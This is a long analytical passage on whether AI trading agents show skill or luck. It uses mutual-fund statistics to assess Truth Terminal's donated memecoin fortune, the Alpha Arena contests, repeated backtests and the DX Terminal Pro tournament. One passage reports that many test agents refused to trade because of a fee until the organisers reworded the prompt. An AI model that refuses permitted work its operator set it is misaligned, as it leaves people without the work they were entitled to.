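Another objection is that alpha is the wrong measure of skill. A manager who earns an extra 10% on $10 million adds $1 million, while one who earns an extra 1% on $10 billion adds $100 million. In *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, Berk and van Binsbergen argue that investors recognise good managers and give them more money, so skill shows up mainly in the size of a fund. They find that differences in skill persist for as long as ten years. Their argument draws on a theory by Jonathan Berk and Richard Green, which predicts that money flows into a good fund until it has no alpha left after costs. Fama and French reply that average alpha after costs is clearly below zero. That is a fair objection to the theory's exact prediction, but a skilled manager could still leave investors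 with no alpha.

### What persistence can show

The most intuitive way to check for luck is to see whether winning funds win again. A common version is to count how many of the funds in the top quarter one year are in the top quarter the next. If results were pure luck and no funds closed, a quarter of those funds would stay in the top quarter the next year, and 1 in 256 would stay there for four more years in a row.

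The result would be close to those figures even if managers had some skill, so it doesn't prove that they have none, as is often claimed. Suppose true alphas have the spread that Fama and French estimated, 1.25% a year, and luck moves each fund's yearly result by about 5%. Then about 27% of top-quarter funds would stay in the top quarter, compared with 25% by luck alone. Among 1,000 funds, that is about 68 repeat winners instead of 62 or 63, a difference too small to notice in a single year.

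Fama and French make the same complaint about persistence tests in general. Ranking funds on a short record mostly sorts them by luck, so a skilled manager often starts the test in the losing group. Fama and French therefore used each fund's whole history.

### Applying these methods to AI agents

A tester can borrow several of these methods for AI agents by listing every agent that started, subtracting from each agent's return what the same market exposure would have earned, and comparing the best agents with simulated agents that have no skill. The simulated agents should all face the same days, as the funds did in Fama and French's version.

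Making the agents' track records as long as possible also helps. Fund researchers have decades of monthly returns and still struggle to detect an alpha of 2%. An agent with a three-month record would need a very large edge to be distinguishable from luck.

A tenfold test is meant to find that kind of edge, which makes mutual funds a less useful comparison. A fund with an alpha of 2.5% a year, which would put it among the best few per cent before expenses, would need about 93 years to make ten times its money from alpha alone. No ordinary share fund tries to do this in a few months. The evidence that fund managers have little skill is therefore almost no guide to whether an agent could build a profitable business, or find an opportunity too small to be worthwhile for a fund with billions of dollars.

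The bootstrap also works badly for agents that take extreme risks. If an agent made nearly all its money on one day, a random draw of days leaves that day out about 37% of the time and includes it twice or more about 26% of the time, so the simulated results depend mostly on how often that day is drawn. More seriously, the method can reuse only days in the agent's record. If an agent trades at 16 times leverage and has never been liquidated, none of its simulated histories will contain a day on which it loses everything.

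A tester can run many copies of an AI agent over the same period, each with a different seed, whereas nobody can rerun Bill Miller's career from 1991. Comparing the copies shows how much of a result came from the model's random choices. Averaging them doesn't remove the luck of the period, which they all share. If half the variance in an agent's results comes from the market and half from the seed, the average of 100 copies still has just over half the variance of a single run, and its standard error is only about 29% smaller. To reduce the variance that comes from the market, the tester has to run the agent in other periods.

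## Truth Terminal and the memecoin that made it rich

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that posts on the social network X. Metatrends cited it as proof that an agent can pass a tenfold test, but its record is much shorter than that of most mutual funds and comes from a single cryptocurrency boom. In January 2025, the coins in the chatbot's wallet were worth, on paper, hundreds of times the $50,000 that an investor had given it six months earlier.

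### From a $50,000 grant to a $43 million wallet

Andy Ayrey, whom the journalist Burt Helm describes as an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, built Truth Terminal out of an earlier experiment called Infinite Backrooms, which began in March 2024 (JW, 2024). In that experiment, two AI models talked to each other without a person, and some of the conversations turned an old shock image called Goatse into a mock religion. Ayrey then trained a version of the open-weight model Llama on similar material and connected it to an account on X. The account began posting in June 2024, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*.

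Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, started chatting with the bot and sent it about $50,000 in bitcoin on 9 July. Nobody told Truth Terminal to multiply the money, which Andreessen called a "no-string-attached unconditional research grant" to the bot and its creator, according to DL News.

On 10 October 2024, someone unconnected with the project created a memecoin named Goatseus Maximus (GOAT). Truth Terminal endorsed it, the price soared, and people began sending GOAT and other coins to the bot's wallet. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* reported about a week later that the wallet held more than $500,000, ten times the grant.

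By late January 2025, Truth Terminal held more than 500 kinds of donated coin with a quoted value of $43 million, according to Vasileva's *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*. That is 860 times the grant. MDZ's later article *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet* puts the bot's gains at $66 million.

The latest figure is far lower. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026), a survey of AI investment agents in cryptocurrency markets, lists holdings of $17,485 on 30 November 2025, about a third of the grant. This figure probably misses some wallets, because the coins of the agents in the survey had fallen 93% on average from their peaks, and a fall of that size would have left about $3 million of the $43 million. Vasileva and Solana Compass' *Truth Terminal* both report that the team moved assets to new addresses,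 and a count of only the old ones would show a collapse even if nobody had lost anything.

### Why a large paper gain can be hard to sell

A memecoin has no business or income behind it, so its price depends entirely on what the next buyer will pay. GOAT started on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a coin by choosing its name, symbol and number of coins (*CoinCLIP*, 2024).

News reports usually give a coin's market value, which is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins. The newsletter amistrongeryet uses an imaginary "Stevecoin" to show how misleading this figure can be. Its inventor issues 150,000,001 coins and sells one to a friend for a dollar. At that price, the remaining coins are worth $150 million, but nobody would pay that much for them.

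Many memecoins trade against a pool, which is a shared fund containing some of the coins and some money. In the most common design, a trade leaves the number of coins multiplied by the amount of money unchanged, so each coin that a holder sells lowers the price of the next. If the pool contains y dollars and someone sells coins with a quoted value of H dollars, the seller receives

H × y / (y + H),

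which is always less than y. The price drops to (y / (y + H))² of its earlier level. Here is what a seller would receive, before fees, from a pool containing $1 million:

| Quoted value of the holding | Money received | Fall in the price |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $91,000 | 17% |
| $1 million | $500,000 | 75% |
| $10 million | $909,000 | 99.2% |
| $25 million | $962,000 | 99.9% |

An agent that had turned $100,000 into $25 million on paper would still have less than $1 million in cash. A patient seller might do better by waiting for new buyers to add money to the pool. But other holders can watch the sale on the blockchain and may rush to sell first.

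Truth Terminal had this problem with much of its wallet. More than $25 million of the $43 million was in one coin, BORI, and Vasileva writes that selling the donated coins would essentially have killed the projects behind them. GOAT was probably easier to sell. Blockworks reported that its ten largest holders owned only about 10% of the supply, and that Ayrey and the bot together held about 0.3%.

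Ayrey did sell some of Truth Terminal's holdings. In January 2025 he arranged a private sale of 15 million units of Fartcoin, another donated memecoin, to avoid crashing the market. According to Jakobson, in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*, Ayrey required the coins to be "held responsibly". They were worth nearly $22 million at the market price of $1.45, though a buyer who accepted that condition would expect a discount. Even at 3.3 cents a coin, the sale would have brought in about $500,000, ten times the grant. Truth Terminal's gain was therefore probably real enough to pass a tenfold test, provided the buyer didn't pay in other memecoins.

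### Gifts instead of trades

Almost all the evidence suggests that Truth Terminal got rich by receiving coins, not by trading them. Blockworks reported that its GOAT was all gifts, and an account quoted by amistrongeryet says the same of its early wealth. The Donut (2024), however, reported that the bot used the grant to buy $20,000 of GOAT. Even if it did, that purchase would not explain the BORI or the Fartcoin, which people gave it. Yu and colleagues class Truth Terminal as a source of investment advice, whereas the agents in the DX Terminal Pro tournament traded memecoins themselves.

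The one-in-ten bound does not apply to gifts, which add to an agent's wealth without a bet. The multiple of 860 is also close to meaningless, because the donated coins did not come from investing the $50,000. If the grant had been $500 and people had sent the same coins, the multiple would have been 86,000.

Yu and colleagues report that Truth Terminal's treasury, which was full of donated coins, made a loss. Their method cannot distinguish a gift from a purchase, so it treats each donated coin as if the bot had bought it at the price on the day it arrived. The loss means that the coins, on the whole, fell in value after the bot received them, not that the bot traded badly.

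### Who approved the posts and controlled the wallet

Ayrey controlled the wallet from the start. According to MDZ, the bot made up an address when Andreessen asked for one, and Ayrey had to create a real wallet to receive the money. In October 2024 he wrote that he managed the wallet and would not change its holdings until there was a transparent process for doing so, as ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* reported. In early 2025 he set up a foundation to hold the bot's assets, an arrangement he called "guardianship" or "custody" in a post quoted by Coinlive. A small council now holds the wallet, according to Solana Compass. Humans therefore made the decision to sell the Fartcoin.

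Ayrey says the model writes all of the posts, but Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* reports that he approved them before they appeared. In an interview with Agnew, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he explained that the model produces alternative continuations, which he calls branches, and he selects among them. Followers saw only the posts he approved, so the public record shows little about how good the model's average post was. The rejected drafts are missing from that record, just as failed agents are missing when an operator announces only the one that passed.

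Investors seem to have cared whether a person was involved in the bot's posts. On 21 October 2024, GOAT fell nearly 60% after a typo in one of them, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. Ayrey explained that the model's spelling gets worse as it reads more of X. GOAT had recovered much of the loss by the time the article was published.

### How many other agents and coins there were

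Truth Terminal became famous because its coin succeeded, so anyone judging that success also needs to know how many other projects failed. Yu and colleagues began with about 1,900 AI-branded cryptocurrency projects and classed 1,035 of them as trading or investment agents. Developers had launched more than 17,000 agents on the Virtuals Protocol platform alone by September 2025.

Few of these agents seem to have traded by themselves. Yu and colleagues examined ten prominent projects and found only three that actively traded with pooled money. They chose the ten for size and variety, so three in ten is not an estimate for the whole market. The share may well be lower among other projects, since the Virtuals team told them that most agents on its platform were fairly basic. Even where an agent's wallet was public, the researchers could not tell whether software or a person had started a trade.

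Most people who bought these agents' coins did badly. Yu and colleagues followed 925,323 wallets that had held the coins of 11 projects, including GOAT. At one point those wallets had combined paper gains of at least $2.4 billion, but by the end of February 2026 they had a combined loss of $191.7 million. GOAT's holders did better than most and were still $24.1 million ahead as a group, although 54% had lost money and only 36% had made any.

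These figures come from projects that were big enough to study. Ordinary memecoins usually disappear much sooner. A coin on Pump.fun "graduates" to a proper exchange if it attracts enough buyers, which required a market value of $69,000 when *CoinCLIP* described the site. *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (2026) found that about 0.6% of coins graduate, half of them within 4.4 minutes of being created. The rate may have been somewhat higher when GOAT appeared, but *The Memecoin Phenomenon* (2025) found that it stayed below 2% every day from October to December 2024. A coin can collapse an hour after graduating, so the share that keeps a value of $69,000 must be smaller still.

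In other datasets, far more memecoins survive. In *MemeChain* (2026), only 9% of the memecoins on Solana, the blockchain that Pump.fun uses, were inactive, compared with 81% on BNB Smart Chain. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) checked 20,327 coins on four blockchains and found that about a third had risen in price, a third had fallen and a third were inactive. But *MemeChain* includes fewer than 12,000 coins from Solana, where people have created millions, and its snapshot may leave out coins that had already vanished. Such omissions can overstate survival, just as they overstated returns in the early mutual fund databases.

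Truth Terminal also had many chances to receive a winning coin. If its 500 or so donated coins had been ordinary Pump.fun launches, each with an independent 0.6% chance of graduating, an average of three would have graduated, with a 95% chance of at least one. Graduating is a much lower bar than producing a $25 million holding, but a wallet that is given 500 coins needs no skill at choosing among them.

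None of this gives the odds that a bot like Truth Terminal would get rich by luck. Most of the agents on Virtuals appeared after GOAT had taken off, and many were probably trying to repeat its success when the idea was no longer new to the market. A fairer comparison would use the joke-posting AI accounts that existed before October 2024, but nobody seems to have counted them.

### Whether attracting attention should count

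Some observers think the gifts show a capability. A viral post quoted by amistrongeryet describes Truth Terminal as a language model that got people to give it resources by being funny, charismatic and persuasive. Ayrey told Agnew that the bot had persuaded him to act on its behalf "through the sheer force of its humor and stickiness". The blockchain analysis company Arkham (2024) saw the episode as the possible start of an "Agentic Economy" in which software could hire freelancers and pay for its own servers, though it conceded that people had set up the wallet.

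The argument has some force. Few chatbots have received $50,000 from a stranger, let alone millions of dollars in coins. Suleyman's 2023 test required an agent to run marketing campaigns, and many human businesses make money by attracting attention, so a tester who accepts profit from advertising has no obvious reason to reject profit from jokes.

It is much harder to say how much of the attention was due to the model. Helm writes that the account had a few dozen followers at first, and that Andreessen's posts about it drew attention before anyone created GOAT. Ayrey picked the account's posts. The novelty of an AI with its own cult and its own money must have helped too, and a second bot might not have that advantage. A tester could measure the model's contribution by running 20 accounts with different seeds and no famous backer. A person would pick the posts from the model's drafts for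 half the accounts, and software would pick them at random for the other half. If most of the 20 attracted large gifts, and the two halves did about equally well, the model would deserve most of the credit.

### What a judge could infer

A judge who looked only at the wallet would have passed Truth Terminal in January 2025 and, if the survey's figure is complete, failed it in November. Truth Terminal has a weaker case for passing under the test's rules. It would fail the 2023 version because it sold nothing on a retail platform. The January 2026 version tests whether an agent can take $100,000 and turn it into $1 million, which suggests that the money should come from using the stake. Truth Terminal's fortune came from gifts that it could have received without a stake.

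The case is modest evidence that a language model can attract a lot of money when a person chooses its posts and a billionaire promotes it. It is not evidence for or against Truth Terminal's trading skill, because an agent that was bad at trading would have received the same coins.

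## Alpha Arena and the repeated backtests of trading agents

Alpha Arena is a better test of an AI agent's trading ability than Truth Terminal, which grew rich on gifts. In this series of public contests, the startup Nof1 gives language models real money that they can increase only by trading. Nof1 set no tenfold target, and no model came close to a tenfold return. But the models all trade under the same conditions, so their results can be compared. A later study that ran six models a total of 91 times shows how much of the difference between models can be luck.

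### The first season

On 18 October 2025, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies, including Bitcoin, Ether and Dogecoin. The contest ended on 3 November. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, all six models worked from the same instructions. Every two or three minutes, each model received recent prices, trading volumes and the state of its account, but no news. It could bet on rising or falling prices, hold or close a position, and choose its own leverage. Its goal was to maximise profit. Each model had one account and one run.

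A trade that Nof1 describes in detail shows how much could depend on a single decision. On 19 October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had $10,259 and bought about $67,000 of Bitcoin futures at roughly $108,000 a coin. It planned to sell if the price reached $111,000 or fell to $106,361. The price rose, and in less than 16 hours the trade made about $1,840, or 18% of the account. If the price had hit the lower limit first, the account would have lost about 10%. Claude was up 23% on its starting money shortly before the sale, but it finished the contest down 31%.

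| Model | Final balance from Protos' figures | Final balance in ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

The table compares the profits and losses in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* with the balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The figures agree for the two winners but not for the four losers. Protos' figures are probably right, because they match the percentages in *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Wins nof1 AI Crypto Trading Challenge With 22% Gain*. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* also puts GPT-5's loss at more than 62%, whereas ForkLog's balance implies 59%. ForkLog took its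 list from Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, and noted that the contest's website showed worse results. Azhang may have compiled the list before the losing models closed their last positions.

By Protos' figures, the six accounts together lost 28% of their money, partly because of fees. Qwen paid $1,654 in fees, nearly three quarters of its final profit, and Gemini paid $1,331 over 238 trades.

Fees had been worse in Nof1's trial runs, where the models traded constantly for tiny gains. Nof1 responded by introducing leverage and changing the prompt to encourage fewer, larger positions. This probably reduced fees, but it also made each result depend on fewer, bigger bets, and so more on luck.

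The results also depended on whether each model tended to bet on rising or falling prices. GPT-5, Gemini and Grok bet on falling prices much more often than the others and took the last three places in both lists. All six models traded the same few coins, whose prices tend to move together, so the effective number of trials was probably well below six.

### How DeepSeek lost its lead

By 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money, according to Protos. DeepSeek's profit peaked at more than $13,000, according to ForkLog, so its account held over $23,000. Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* lists the account at $14,764 on 31 October, 48% above its starting balance. Three days later it held $10,489, a gain of just under 5%. DeepSeek had lost more than half of its peak balance in about a week, and Qwen won the contest.

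A trader with no edge has at most a 50% chance of doubling its money at some point, by the same argument that gives it at most a 10% chance of a tenfold return. If six such traders bet independently and each had the full 50% chance, at least two would double their money 89% of the time. The models had lower chances because they were not trying to double their money, but two doublings among six leveraged accounts are still weak evidence of skill.

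While the contest was still running, Nof1 warned that "early successes may be the result of luck". It listed the small sample, the short period and the influence of the prompt among the season's flaws, and reported that the models' rankings had changed from one trial run to the next.

The models' habits were more stable than their rankings. Qwen consistently took the largest positions and reported the most confidence, while GPT-5 reported the least. Reported confidence seemed unrelated to results. Claude rarely bet on falling prices. A contest like this can therefore show how much risk a model tends to take long before it can show whether the model trades well.

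Small details of the prompt mattered too. In early versions, the price lists ran from newest to oldest. Several models read them in the opposite direction, even though the prompt explained the order, and so mistook rising prices for falling ones. Nof1 fixed this by reversing the lists. A model that lost money this way would have looked like a bad trader, when its main problem was misreading the prompt.

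### Season 1.5 and Grok's four accounts

Nof1's next contest, season 1.5, gave each model more than one attempt. Eight models traded American technology shares for two weeks in four competitions, with $10,000 per model in each, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor. The models could use a variety of signals in one competition, were told to act defensively in another, saw how their rivals were doing in a third, and used high leverage in the fourth. The season, which had $320,000 at stake in total, ended on 3 December 2025, according to Aigazine.

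The 32 accounts together lost about a third of their money, and only six made a profit. The best result came from Grok 4.20, a model from Elon Musk's xAI that had entered as a "mystery model". In the competition where models could see their rivals' performance, it turned $10,000 into $14,673. It made 158 trades there, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt.

When Grok's best account stood at $13,459, Aigazine also reported that the model was profitable under all four strategies. Finviz's *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models In Live Stock Trading* describes a leaderboard on which versions of Grok held four of the top six places. If all four were Grok 4.20, they account for four of the six profits. But the student project *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments* also lists the older Grok 4 among the eight models, so one of the four could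 have been Grok 4.

Grok 4.20 was clearly the most successful model of the season, but it is less certain than the headlines suggest that all four of its accounts made a profit. Finviz gives it about $11,060 for every $10,000 it started with. If that is the average of its four final balances, they add up to $44,240. Subtracting the best account leaves $29,567 for the other three, which started with $30,000, so at least one of them would have made a loss. Finviz also gives the overall return as 10–12%, and at 12% the other three would have made a combined profit of $127. The figures may also come from different days.

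### The odds of four profits out of four

Suppose that Grok 4.20 did make a profit in all four competitions. If a model has an even chance of a profit in each, and the results are independent, it has a 1 in 16 chance of making a profit in all four. The chance that at least one of eight models does so is 1 − (15/16)⁸, or 40%. If the chance of a profit in each competition is 35%, close to the one third of models that made money in the first season, the figure falls to 11%. In season 1.5, only six of the 32 accounts (19%) made a profit, and at that rate the figure is 1%.

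However, Grok's four results were probably not independent. The four competitions used the same kind of shares, apparently over the same two weeks, and only the instructions differed. If a model tends to buy certain shares whatever its instructions, one lucky choice can make all four accounts profitable.

| Chance of a profit in each competition | All four results independent | Mixed case | One result repeated four times |
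|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 93% | 99.6% |
| 35% | 11% | 80% | 97% |
| 19% | 1% | 55% | 81% |

*Chance that at least one of eight models profits in all four competitions. In the mixed case, each model has an even chance that one result decides all four of its competitions.*

The season probably belongs somewhere between the first and last columns. Azhang told Bloomberg that Claude mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini readily bet on falling ones, and Qwen readily used heavy leverage. Such habits carry over from one competition to another and make a model's results similar. But Grok's best account gained 47% while its four accounts together gained only 10–12%, so its results still differed between accounts.

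Similarity between models has the opposite effect, because it lowers the effective number of trials. But Grok evidently traded differently from the rest, since most of them lost money. If it did win all four, the other seven models made a profit in only two of their 28 attempts. That makes skill more plausible, but Grok could also have happened to favour the right shares for two weeks. Running it again in other months would distinguish between these explanations much better than running it under four prompts at once.

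Winners are common in contests like these even when most competitors do badly. The Flat Circle blog tracked 11 AI trading arenas. At least one model made money in every arena, but the median model was profitable in only two. Chance could easily produce that pattern. If each arena had eight models, each with an independent 35% chance of making a profit, an arena would have at least one winner 97% of the time, and all 11 would have one 70% of the time.

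Survivorship bias could also make AI agents as a group look worse than they are, if the most profitable ones are missing from public contests. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that no AI trading bot he follows has shown a lasting edge. He added that once such strategies start to work, their owners will have good reason to keep quiet.

When Bloomberg published its report in 2026, Nof1 was still preparing season two, in which it planned to let the models search the web, think for longer and take several steps before trading. In late November, Sina used the title *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) to ask what Alpha Arena's "two seasons" had tested. The article's tags mention cryptocurrency and American shares, so the two seasons were probably the first season and season 1.5. Nof1 does not appear to have published any results from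 season two by late November.

### Running the same models 91 times

A backtest lets an agent trade on past prices, so a researcher can repeat the same trading days as often as they like, which is impossible in a live market. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) used repeated backtests to measure how much one model's results vary. ("Beta" is exposure to the market.) Six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash and three versions of Claude, completed 91 runs in total.

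Each run covered one of three periods: 2 January to 11 November 2026, when a fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained 12.1%; 2022, when the fund lost 18.6%; and 2020, when it crashed and recovered to finish 17.2% up. An agent started with $100,000, made decisions after every fifth trading day, and could hold up to ten shares from a list of 56 large American companies. It could not borrow or bet on falling prices. In 48 of the runs, Wang replaced the company names with aliases such as S01 and S02 to make it harder for a model to recognise a share and remember what happened to it.

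Two runs of the same model in the same period that differed only in their seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In 2026, the average returns of the best and worst models were only 8.7 points apart. These are GPT-5.6 Luna's returns for that period with the company names hidden:

| Seed | First run | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +6.1% | +7.4% |
| 1 | +8.6% | +7.3% |
| 2 | +1.5% | +16.1% |

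The best and worst of these six runs differ by 14.6 points, more than the best and worst models do. Only one run, which made 16.1%, beat the market. A tester who saw only that run would have concluded that the agent beat the market.

Wang's seeds fix only which alias each company receives, not the randomness in the models' answers. Reruns with the same seed therefore also differed, by an average of 5.4 points. The aliases seem to have mattered very little, and most of the gap probably comes from the models' randomness, although Wang also made small changes to the software between some of the runs.

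The gaps would almost certainly be larger in a contest like Alpha Arena. Wang's agents kept about half their money in cash and used no leverage, yet ended more than five points apart after most of a year. Claude's Bitcoin trade in the first season moved its account by 18% in less than a day. Each model ran only once, so nobody can say whether Qwen would have beaten DeepSeek in a second run over the same 17 days.

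### Exposure, alpha and random trades

Wang split each run's return into alpha and exposure to the market, company size, growth shares and momentum. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. If the runs had been independent, luck alone should have produced four or five significant results at the usual 5% level. But many runs share a model and a period, so the effective number of trials is much smaller than 91.

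A good return is not enough to show skill. The most profitable run in the table above, by GPT-5.6 Luna, returned 16.1% and had an estimated alpha of 11.1% a year, but the alpha's t-statistic was only 1.7. The earlier run with the same seed had an alpha of −4.0%.

A typical run's alpha had a standard error of 7.2% a year, so an agent with a true alpha of 5% a year would show a significant result only about a tenth of the time. The average alpha over all the runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so the models' choice of shares probably added nothing and may have cost them money. An edge large enough to grow these accounts tenfold within a year would have been obvious.

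In the median run, exposure accounted for 78% of the return. This share is based on the size of each part, ignoring its sign. For example, if exposure added 7 points to a return and alpha subtracted 2, exposure's share would be 7/9, or 78%.

Holding cash can make an agent look skilled even when it loses money. In 2022 all six models lost less on average than the S&P 500 fund, but they had only 44% of their money in shares. An account that is half in cash loses about half as much when the market falls. The agents' timing was poor in 2020, when they held 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak, 14% at its lowest point and only 42% at the end of June, after much of the recovery.

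Wang also compared the agents' trades with random ones. If an agent buys shares in a bank, for example, the software replaces the bank with a random company from the same sector, keeps the day and direction of the trade, and calculates what the agent would have earned over the next five days. It does this for every trade in a run and repeats the process 1,000 times. If the agent has no skill at choosing companies, its real result should rank near the middle of the 1,000 random ones.

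The average run ranked at the 54th percentile, compared with the 50th expected from no skill. Seven runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th, while chance would put four or five at each end. Wang then swapped the companies in whole portfolios, keeping the sectors and the amounts held, and the average rank was the 48th percentile.

This comparison uses more data than judging a run by its return, because a run can contain hundreds of trades. It also removes much of the luck of the period, since the random trades happen on the same days as the real ones. It cannot detect skill at choosing sectors or deciding when to hold cash, because the random trades copy those decisions. When Wang allowed replacements from any sector, the portfolios' average rank rose to 55, so the agents' choice of sectors may have helped a little.

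In a further experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash traded without news, which should have lowered their returns if they had been earning money by reading it. Over 18 pairs of runs, the average return fell by only 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 3.4 to a gain of 2.7. Giving the agents headlines about the wrong companies lowered returns by 2.2 points, also within the range of chance. When they saw the correct headlines, the agents had given news as the reason for 29% of their decisions.

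The amount of risk depended much more on the instructions. A rule to keep 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain or risky cut GPT-5.6 Luna's share of money in stocks by 30 percentage points. In another experiment, the prompt told three models that they could hold positions worth up to twice their own money, but none of them borrowed. In Alpha Arena, where the prompt encouraged large positions, Claude took a Bitcoin position worth more than six times its account. A developer can probably make an agent gamble by changing its instructions, without making it any better at trading.

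### What a backtest can get wrong

Repeated runs average out a model's random choices, but they cannot correct a mistake that every run shares, such as using news before it was published. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share after good news about the company and bets against it after bad news. When the software matched headlines to prices by date alone, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. The market closes at 4 p.m., so a headline from that evening counted as known before the close. With the correct publication times and trades at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

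A model may also remember the test period. When GPT-5.6 Luna was asked how particular shares had moved during 2022, without being given any data, its answers had a correlation of 0.69 with the real moves. The correlation was 0.25 for the period after its training data ended. However, showing the model the companies' real names did not improve its forecasts, so the memory seems to have helped it little.

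The list of companies has its own survivorship bias, because Wang chose companies that are large today. An equal investment in all 56 would have gained 40.1% in 2020, more than twice the gain of the S&P 500 fund. Agents that choose from such a list have an unfair advantage over the market, which makes their lack of alpha more striking.

The study tested only agents that traded shares of large companies, made decisions roughly weekly, and had no tools or long-term memory. Most of the models were mid-sized, one was very small, and none was among the strongest available in late 2026. The three Claude models had only one seed per period. Wang, the sole author, also wrote the benchmark software, but it is open source, so others can check the results. The findings are good evidence that a general-purpose model with public prices and news has no edge in trading shares of large American companies.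 They are much weaker evidence about agents that trade every few minutes, use private data or run a business.

### The case for skill in Agent Market Arena

*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reached more favourable conclusions. It introduced Agent Market Arena, a live test in which agents decide once a day whether to buy, sell or hold Bitcoin, Ether, or shares in Tesla or the drug company BioMarin. The researchers combined four agent designs with five language models. After two months, they concluded that the agents had shown "genuine reasoning ability", and that an agent's design affected its results more than its language model did.

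Their best-known result is for InvestorAgent, a design that stores its past decisions in memory. Using GPT-4.1, it achieved a Sharpe ratio of 6.47 on Tesla, compared with 6.00 for simply holding the shares. But it earned 40.8%, less than the 46.9% from holding them. Most of its return probably came from owning Tesla while the price was rising, which requires no skill at timing.

Two months is also a very short time for measuring a Sharpe ratio, because chance alone typically moves the yearly figure by about 2.5 in either direction. DeepFundAgent reached 2.45 on Bitcoin, which Qian and colleagues took as a sign that memory helps an agent adapt. If all 20 combinations of design and model had traded Bitcoin independently with no edge, the best would have scored at least 2.45 about 97% of the time. The real agents probably traded more alike, which lowers that probability, but 2.45 is still weak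 evidence of skill.

The claim that the model matters less than the design also seems doubtful for Tesla. InvestorAgent earned 40.8% with GPT-4.1, 33.0% with GPT-4o and 10.6% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Wang's results suggest that some of that 30-point range could be luck, but measuring how much would require repeated runs with each model.

Even so, Wang's study does not rule out that better-designed agents can trade with skill, because its agents lacked the memory and the teams of specialised models that Qian and colleagues tested. Running InvestorAgent several times through Wang's three periods and comparing its trades with random ones could test this.

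## DX Terminal Pro: 3,505 agents built on one model

Alpha Arena gave each model one account, or four at most. DX Terminal Pro, a tournament that ran from 26 February to 18 March 2026, used a single model to run 3,505 accounts at once, all with real money. It set no tenfold target, but it is probably the closest yet to a mass test of whether AI agents can multiply a stake.

DX Research Group (DXRG), a company that builds experimental markets for AI agents, organised the tournament, and its staff wrote both papers on the results. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, April 2026) described how the agents worked. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, September 2026) reported the overall returns and covered both the tournament and a later group of agents.

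### How the tournament worked

Each owner put ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, into an account that only an agent could trade with. The agents bought and sold 12 memecoins created for the tournament, which nobody could trade anywhere else while it lasted. Every purchase or sale cost 2.3% of the amount traded.

All the agents used Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. About every five minutes, each agent received recent prices, its holdings and its owner's instructions, then chose to buy, sell or do nothing. Owners set five sliders for choices such as trade size and frequency, and could write strategies in ordinary language. They could also pause the agent or withdraw unspent ether, but they could not pick a trade.

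From the seventh day, the coin with the lowest market value dropped out at intervals until one coin remained. The ether left in each eliminated coin's pool was used to buy the leading coin, and the eliminated coin's holders received some of the leading coin as compensation.

Winning and losing accounts ran on the same model, so a big winner's result could have come from its owner's instructions or from luck, but not from a better model.

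The results also depended on DXRG's prompt. In one test version, a sentence about the 2.3% fee was in the eighth paragraph, and agents mentioned the fee in only 3% of their written reasoning. When DXRG moved the sentence to the first paragraph, that rose to 74%. Many test agents then refused to trade because of the fee, so DXRG changed the prompt to compare the fee with the coins' typical daily moves of 10–50%. DXRG kept the final prompt unchanged for all 21 days. A more cautious prompt might have led to fewer trades and smaller losses with the same model.

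### Returns across all the accounts

The median account finished with 0.492 times its stake, and 16.2% of accounts, or about 570, made a profit. Yet owners deposited 4,984 ether in total and withdrew 4,589, or 92%.

Barton and colleagues do not explain how these figures fit together. The most likely reason is that large accounts lost a smaller share of their money than small ones. Suppose nine owners deposit 0.1 ether each and lose half of it, while a tenth owner deposits 10 ether and withdraws 9.6. The median account loses half its money, but the ten owners together withdraw 92% of what they put in.

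The owner of a large account did not necessarily trade well. The April paper counts an account as profitable if it ends above the amount "deployed", after fees. If the median is calculated on the same basis, ether that an owner deposited and withdrew without trading would raise the 92% without affecting the median. It is also unclear whether the total includes ether that participants committed to particular coins before the launch, a step DXRG (2026) described in its announcement.

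Neither paper reports the best account's return or whether any account made ten times its stake. But accounts that made a tenfold return and withdrew it in ether can have deposited at most 459 of the total 4,984 ether, because ten times any larger sum would exceed what all the owners withdrew.

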